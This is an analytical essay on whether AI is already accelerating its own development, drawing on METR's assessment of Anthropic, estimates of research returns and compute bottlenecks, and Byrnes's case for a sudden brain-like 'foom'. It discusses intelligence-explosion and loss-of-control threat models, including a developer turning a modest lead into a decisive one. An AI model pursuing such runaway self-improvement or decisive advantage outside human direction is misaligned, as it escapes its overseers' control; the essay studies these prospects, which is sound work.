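Yudkowsky had expected economic output to lag behind AI ability. In the 2021 discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he argued that world output is the sum of so many production processes, each with its own bottlenecks, that a big improvement in one step hardly changes the total.

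But Yudkowsky's reasons have held up less well than his forecast. He argued that an almost complete ability earns almost nothing, and compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". Today's models are also incomplete, yet companies pay billions of dollars a year for them. Several rivals are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars, which looks much more like Christiano's picture of a growing industry than like a surprise from a small laboratory.

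In the comments on the wager, Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. Because he thought such a boom unlikely even by 2045, its absence as of 2026 is only weak evidence against his view. Yudkowsky listed a four-year doubling of the world economy among the things he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

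Christiano can also say that a model with poor judgement isn't yet the "slightly worse" version of a superhuman AI that his argument was about. Yudkowsky can defend the missing foom in the same way, but both defences get weaker as AI improves. If AI keeps improving at its present rate without the four-year doubling that Christiano's slow takeoff requires, he will eventually be unable to use this defence.

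## Is AI now speeding up AI research?

People did most of the work that took language models from failing at multiplication to proving famous conjectures. AI now does a growing share of the work of improving models, and there is fairly good evidence that it has sped up progress at one leading company, Anthropic. The evidence ranges from counts of code, which are a poor measure of speed, to an outside assessment based on Anthropic's internal data.

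### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% counting scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that the 26% covers work where Claude can do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise.

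Neither figure measures speed. If a programmer who used to write ten functions a day now has Claude write eight of them and still finishes ten, AI's share is 80% and output hasn't changed. AI may also take over work that wasn't the main source of delay. If writing code takes a fifth of a project's time and the rest is spent waiting for experiments, a model that writes code instantly shortens the project by only a fifth.

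The amount of code is a slightly better guide. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models suggest that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and the condition is hard to meet, since code that takes almost no effort to write is often longer than it needs to be.

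Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its employees in March 2026. Their median estimate was that its model Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, though the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

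Accurate reports of speed can also mislead, because AI leads people to take on tasks that would not otherwise be worth doing. A researcher who can make twenty charts in the time one used to take is twenty times faster at making charts, but the project may have needed only two. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about the speed and value of people's work in its own survey.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

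A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they needed to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown was measured with tools that are now long out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is still a reason to distrust surveys.

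METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI, which made the experiment unreliable. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so nobody could tell how long they had spent on the task. METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit and calls them "only very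 weak evidence" of its size.

The two trials suggest that AI went from hindering these programmers to helping them within about a year. They provide little evidence about AI's effect at an AI company in late 2026, where the models are far better and the work includes choosing experiments as well as maintaining software.

### AI that improves its own training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, is a clear case of AI speeding up the development of AI. An engineer gives it a program to improve and another program that scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more proposals. DeepMind reported several gains in Google's own systems:

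| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|---|---|
| The way Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres | Recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity |
| A multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| A low-level routine used by transformers | Ran up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip | Removed unnecessary parts; DeepMind gave no figure for the chip as a whole |

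Gemini had helped to train Gemini, so the loop was real but weak. A 1% saving on a three-month training run brings the next model forward by less than a day. Large improvements to single routines had only a small effect on the much larger process they were part of, as Hanson would have expected from his example of the tractor with thousands of parts. AlphaEvolve also needs a program that can score every attempt, so it is much better suited to speeding up a routine than to choosing what to research.

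AI has since also done research work that is less mechanical. Chan and colleagues cite systems that sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. In an early demonstration, an automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. These cases show that AI can do more of the research process, but they don't measure how much faster the field is moving.

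### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the overall pace directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

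The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

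Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that reading harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said it was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. A new training method, for example, can speed up progress even if people do all the research. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. The first reasoning models appeared more than a year before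 the end of METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone can't explain a further speed-up after October 2025. But developers may still have been getting better at training them.

Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed it to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It might not settle the question, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

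METR also disclosed weaknesses in the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving its models. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

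The public numbers alone make some acceleration likely and a doubling plausible. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends much more on trusting METR, which also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used public information to make a rough estimate of how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

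Suppose that half of all progress used to come from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because their contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. Cotra used a range of two to three times. She assumed that researchers and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. In her simple model, progress on methods then rises with the square root of research labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast.

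The faster researchers work, the sooner they use up the easy improvements, so Cotra guessed that they would need to be about ten times as fast to maintain the new pace after several months. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic staff have reported informally. The agreement is only mild support, because such reports have been unreliable before and her answer could easily change with different assumptions.

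Cotra's calculation also shows how much factors other than researchers' speed hold research back. If she is right, AI has made each researcher about ten times as fast but has only doubled Anthropic's progress.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

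Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

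The company's position then changed quickly. In an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it filed another amendment saying that it had. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before that filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the filing is about the company's future research, while the earlier statement covers only one model.

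Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast. The company knows more than any outsider about its next models, but it was about to sell shares to investors who would welcome faster progress, which is a reason for caution. In August, though, its public statement had been more conservative than its private analysis. Based on METR's report and the policy, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

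### Two objections

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to a sudden explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to keep progress at the same rate. A company's researchers could then work much faster without speeding up its progress. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that the loop is too weak, but by a smaller margin.

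Naam wrote in September that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report has since weakened the case against any unusual acceleration, at least at Anthropic, but a doubling is far less than runaway acceleration. Naam's point about rising difficulty also fits Cotra's calculation, in which most of the researchers' extra speed does not become extra progress. He admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

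Another critic, Eryk Salvaggio, asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is when people decide what a system should improve and how to score it. An automated loop needs some signal to replace human judgement. In programming, that signal can be whether the code passes its tests, but somebody still has to choose the tests and notice when they no longer measure anything useful. Salvaggio compares a loop without outside direction to a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker, which amplifies the sound into noise.

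Salvaggio supports this with an experiment on open-ended research. The experimenters gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The agents had to design a study, run it and interpret the results, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They used feedback poorly and continued with approaches that had clearly failed instead of starting again.

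This is strong evidence that those agents could not run a research programme alone. Salvaggio is also right that the present process isn't what Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term for, because no mind is rewriting the procedures it thinks with. But a process can speed up without a "self". If Claude saves researchers months of work on the next Claude, and that model saves them more on the one after, there is a feedback loop even though people choose every goal. The objection is much stronger against the idea that people can soon leave the loop than against METR's estimate that the loop is already speeding up progress.

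### Neither a fizzle nor an explosion

Yudkowsky tested for a feedback loop by asking whether changing its inputs makes a lasting difference. He guessed that ten-year-old computers would delay Intel's next doubling by only a month. METR's figures imply a much stronger effect at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and progress that now takes twelve months would take about nineteen. The 80% is a guess, but even half that share would leave a bigger effect than he guessed for Intel.

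By this standard the loop exists. Yudkowsky expected a closed loop to either fizzle or explode, and this one has done neither. Progress roughly doubled in speed in a year, while outsiders could still study it and publish reports. That looks like the gradual rise he thought would need an unlikely balance.

It isn't a clean test, because Anthropic's loop is far from closed. People lead most of the research, and the company keeps adding compute. In a nuclear reactor with a multiplication factor k of only 0.5, each neutron supplied from outside leads, on average, to half a neutron in the next round, a quarter in the one after, and so on. The total is twice what the source supplies, and it stays there for as long as the source keeps running. A weak loop could likewise double the pace of research while people provide a steady supply of ideas and chips, but the loop would die out if they stopped.

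A strong loop could also look like this at first. In the earlier worked example, growth that would slow down and growth that would become infinite were almost indistinguishable after a year, and METR has only about a year of faster progress to examine. So we can't tell from the doubling which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

Today's partial loop, in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest, counts modestly against the idea that any useful amount of self-improvement must quickly become all or nothing. Yudkowsky could answer that he always expected people to push AI up to the critical point, and that a partial loop is what the approach to that point looks like. That answer will get harder to defend as people do less of the work. If AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26% to nearly all of it, and progress then settled for years at four times the old pace, the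 "keyhole" for a gradual takeoff would have been much wider than he thought.

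## Could the present feedback loop run away?

To run away, Anthropic's feedback loop would have to keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no more hardware. The available estimates put AI research close to the point where that becomes possible, some above it and some below, and all of them are very uncertain.

### Measuring the returns to research

Chan and colleagues consider a future in which AI does all AI research. Progress then accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. They take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

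Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort. They measured results with existing estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance had fallen. The 90% range for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two fields start below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38.

Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort at a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled each year. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, as they estimate, these figures give an r of just under 1. Changing how research effort is measured can therefore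 move r across the threshold.

Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better methods may have come from added compute, which would inflate the estimates. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise r.

Chan and colleagues averaged the results for the three fields to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. They assumed that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, about as fast as it does now, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

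That result depends on r and also on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers normally duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and blame the limited data, but they hope that r itself is more reliable. If r stayed the same and doubling the number of researchers made progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is a more usual assumption, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

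It could also come sooner, because the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They got this figure by dividing the ten trillion fragments of text the company can generate in a day by the half a million a model produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current models.

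### What one more point is worth

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, without assuming that AI does all the research. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must be above 1:

- **The return to research** is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. They put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
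- **The effect of efficiency on ability** is how much a model improves when training becomes more efficient. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability.
- **The effect of ability on research** is how much more productive research becomes when the AI helping with it gains a point. Nobody has measured this well.

The first two quantities determine how large the third must be. Gaining one point requires roughly 15% more efficiency, which requires roughly 15% more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have kept pace if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

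Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

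The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. Even Cotra's guess of a tenfold gain for Anthropic's researchers would fall short. In her model, that gain speeds up work on better methods only about threefold, which is less than 8% per point over the same 16 points.

However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last five points alone, the current figure would be about 15%, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models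 released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself now but could become strong enough soon.

### Chips for experiments

AIs that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If testing limits their progress, adding more of these AIs will achieve little.

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate was 2.58, on a scale where 0 means that research needs both in fixed proportions and anything above 1 means that they are good substitutes. This suggests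 that many more researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

They then assumed that a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as a leading training run. Those runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate fell to about zero, which would mean extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would make the experiments and the leading training run cheaper in the same proportion.

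The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio could badly distort the second result if the true ratio changed over time, but would do no harm if it stayed constant.

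Ho and Whitfill tried an assumption between these extremes, in which extra researchers always help but help less if compute stays fixed. This cut their estimates of r by a factor of three, to between about 0.4 and 0.6, which means progress would eventually slow down.

Software progress could accelerate a great deal before limited compute held it back. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a standard formula in which compute eventually limits research. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A year's worth of progress would still take only twelve days, which is easily fast enough for the milder kind of intelligence explosion.

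Much depends on whether small experiments are good enough for finding and testing better algorithms. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and test. The transformer fits this pattern, since its advantage grew with model size. But developers already use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think AI might find better ways to do this.

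Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they were looking for them. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. This is plausible, but the past decade offers little evidence of how much they would find.

### Data and work that AI can't do

Models also need training data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are. Models can get around this by learning from their own attempts when the results can be checked. That suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and quickly measure whether it runs faster. In biology, checking a result might mean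 waiting weeks for cells to grow.

Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that a shortage of data wouldn't stop an explosion. The success of reasoning models supports his claim for mathematics and programming, but there is much less evidence for skills such as choosing a good research question, where checking an answer can take months.

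Tasks that AI can't do also limit how far it can speed up research, but their share can shrink. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always need people, but an explosion is still possible if their share falls quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimated how quickly it is falling by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. The estimated return was 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency. An explosion requires both to be above 1, but their 95% ranges extend down to 0.60 and 0.45. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations.

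Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the 49% figure a lot. The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments, and including it could lower the chance of an explosion. The capability figure may also be too high, because METR's tasks have clearer instructions and answers than much real research.

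Present agents also run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain, but their returns diminished much more slowly. Millions of such agents might repeat the same easy discoveries.

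### Three months of training

An idea for improving AI has to be built into a working model before it can contribute to the next round of self-improvement. Leading training runs can take three months or more, which limits how short each round can be.

The 17-month calculation assumes that the time needed to train new models doesn't slow progress. Its third doubling of efficiency takes about two and a half months, and its ninth takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace, developers would have to fit several doublings into each new model or improve the AI workforce without training a new model.

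Engineers can already make a finished model cheaper to run, which immediately gives them more AI workers for the same money, or give it further training on particular skills. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training would also let developers reach a given level of ability in less time, but they say it is unclear how far these methods can go. If the rounds stopped getting shorter, progress might settle at a fast but steady pace.

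### Faster at research, but not at everything

AI could also speed up its own development without improving as quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities contribute to the feedback loop, so an AI might become very good at making training programs run faster while remaining mediocre at negotiating contracts or managing hospitals.

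Better algorithms would normally improve the broad capabilities too, but the gains would shrink if those capabilities depend on data that the loop doesn't produce. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work that nobody can score cleanly.

AI may also speed up some parts of the research more than others. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the compute needed for that stage, training becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

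A narrow AI might still discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples. Without such a discovery, a narrow acceleration would fall well short of foom. Recent models are strong in proofs and weak in judgement, which looks more like a narrow acceleration than a broad one.

### Compared with weeks or hours

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his core argument would still hold if a foom took two years, and 17 months is within that limit. Progress is very fast by the end, but efficiency rises only about 360-fold over the whole period, a gain that would take a little over three years at today's pace. An AI three years ahead of the present trend could be enormously powerful, but the calculation doesn't show that it would be far more powerful than everything else on Earth.

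If the same curve continues, the calculation becomes much more like foom. Progress takes 17 months to become ten times as fast, less than two more months to become a hundred times as fast, and then about five days to become a thousand times as fast. The model reaches timescales of weeks and hours only at the end, where its assumptions are least believable. By then, training runs would have to take days or less, and the AI workforce would need to test its ideas with the same chips it had at the start.

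Even then, the final burst would follow more than a year of visible acceleration, so governments and rival companies would have some warning unless the developer kept its best models and its rate of progress secret. In 2008, by contrast, Yudkowsky imagined that an obscure project might surprise everyone.

### What the 22 authors claim

Chan and colleagues make a more cautious claim than foom, and Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, put their names to it. They say that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They call an intelligence explosion possible and describe a "coherent pathway" to one. They argue that governments should prepare urgently because the consequences could include people losing control of AI.

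*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the pioneers consider an explosion far from certain. They don't give a probability or a date for one. They accept that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough to start it, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They don't predict that one AI would leave all the others behind, but they warn that a state or company might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They say the spread of technology could help prevent this.

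Some of them have individually made stronger claims. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Clark gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. That would be full automation, which leads to an explosion only if the returns are high enough.

The number of eminent authors makes the possibility hard to dismiss, but they add little evidence about r. Their tenfold figure is based on the estimates by Ho and Whitfill, and Whitfill also worked on both the study of compute and the 15% threshold. The papers also share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, which would allow much better estimates.

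## Could foom still come from a different kind of AI?

Estimates of whether AI research could lead to runaway self-improvement are based on today's neural networks, mostly language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that foom will instead come from a new kind of AI that learns as a brain does, discovered by a small group. He expects it to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability within about two years, and possibly within a week. If he is right, the progress of language models so far doesn't test whether foom will happen.

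Byrnes hopes nobody makes this discovery soon. He thinks that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see a smooth path from language models to superintelligence, and that most of them consider his view unlikely or already refuted.

### What language models lack

Byrnes's standard for general AI is the ability to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Humans can do this without outside help, but current AI needs people to assign its tasks and keep the project on course. He expects language models to keep needing this help, whatever developers add to them.

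In later posts he attributed the limit to how the models learn. Spending months on a new subject changes a person's brain, but a language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training. Whatever it learns while working therefore has to fit into the text it can process at once.

Byrnes proposed an experiment in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Developers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks and ask it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, because the later concepts depend on the earlier ones and it would have to work them all out again for every fragment of text it produced.

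Another commenter replied that a model can write notes on what it has understood, in words that suit it, and build on them at the next step. Byrnes thinks such notes would only make the textbook longer. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

### A brain on a gaming chip

Byrnes cites the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, as evidence that a better design exists. It has about 100 million repeating units, which he believes all use more or less the same learning method. The plan for the whole brain fits into a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. In his view, developers of language models make up for not having it with huge amounts of hardware and engineering.

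He guesses that an AI with this core could match a human while running on a single gaming graphics chip, and could even train on one. Training would take about a thousand times less compute than GPT-4, and so about 25,000 times less than Grok 4. In practice he expects researchers to use ten or so data-centre chips for a couple of weeks, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

This estimate is close to Yudkowsky's guess about a desktop computer and has little more support. Byrnes bases it on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, that is thousands of times more than a gaming chip could store, so he has to assume an AI could do without nearly all of them.

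The exact figure may not matter much, though. One commenter's rough estimate of the computing a brain does in a lifetime is fifteen times higher than Byrnes's figure for training, but the commenter put the cost at about $200,000, which a small company could pay.

### Why the last stretch would be short

Byrnes thinks researchers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence once a brain-like AI did anything impressive. By his account, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years.

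His reason again is how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model begins by imitating human text, which makes it useful early but gives it no obvious way to go beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in board games. Byrnes compares it to the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language without having grown up with a grammatical language. An AI that could reach human understanding this way should be able to go beyond it.

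Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the AI could do anything that language models can't, and until then few people would take notice of it. Afterwards, its makers could add neurons, speed it up and run many copies. Byrnes argues that a gradual takeoff needs an obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he can't think of one.

His version of foom keeps the local jump and much of the speed, but it doesn't need recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind the original argument. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on that mechanism, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else. He expects this kind of foom in perhaps 5 to 25 years, or possibly later.

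The record on small teams hasn't changed Byrnes's mind. He originally wrote that Christiano had called Yudkowsky's expectation of a small group a failed prediction. After a commenter pointed out that Christiano had used those words about a different forecast, on the Higgs boson, Byrnes changed the sentence to say that Christiano had cited the expectation as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. The correction is fair. Christiano did write that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had at the time of the debate, but he was judging how likely a future scenario is, and that scenario can't have failed yet.

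### Would anyone find it all at once?

The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that people will find one suddenly. Evolution built it in steps, and each step had to be useful enough to survive. One commenter suggested that the brain might combine twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover, so researchers who found a few would have a mediocre AI and a lot of work left. Another answered that someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. We don't know enough about the cortex to say which view is closer to the truth.

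Greenblatt made a more practical objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a weaker and less efficient version of any new design to come first, on a much larger cluster of chips and perhaps combined with language models. He thinks somebody would have a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Even a simple idea can take a long time to turn into something powerful. He pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed years to get from that core to today's models.

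Evidence from games partly supports both men. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best. Greenblatt warned that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. That increase would be a serious obstacle for a hobbyist with one chip, but not for a company with a data centre.

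Scott Alexander expects such a company to be the first to develop a different kind of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he argues that if language models stop improving with scale, the leading developers will try the existing alternatives and devote their chips to the best one. Progress would then continue from where language models left off, at the same rate.

He estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally big idea within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. This is a very rough way to forecast a discovery, but it suggests a new design could come soon enough to worry about.

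Alexander's argument is stronger against the idea that foom would start in somebody's basement than against the idea of a sudden jump in capability. If Byrnes is right about efficiency, the data centres that companies have built for language models are the kind of hardware overhang Yudkowsky described in 2008. The compute that trained Grok 4 would be enough for 25,000 of Byrnes's training runs. A company that found the new design could use all of that compute on it within days, so progress needn't continue "at the same rate". Alexander also thinks the big developers won't risk pursuing alternatives while language models keep improving. That leaves more time for somebody outside those companies to find the new design first.

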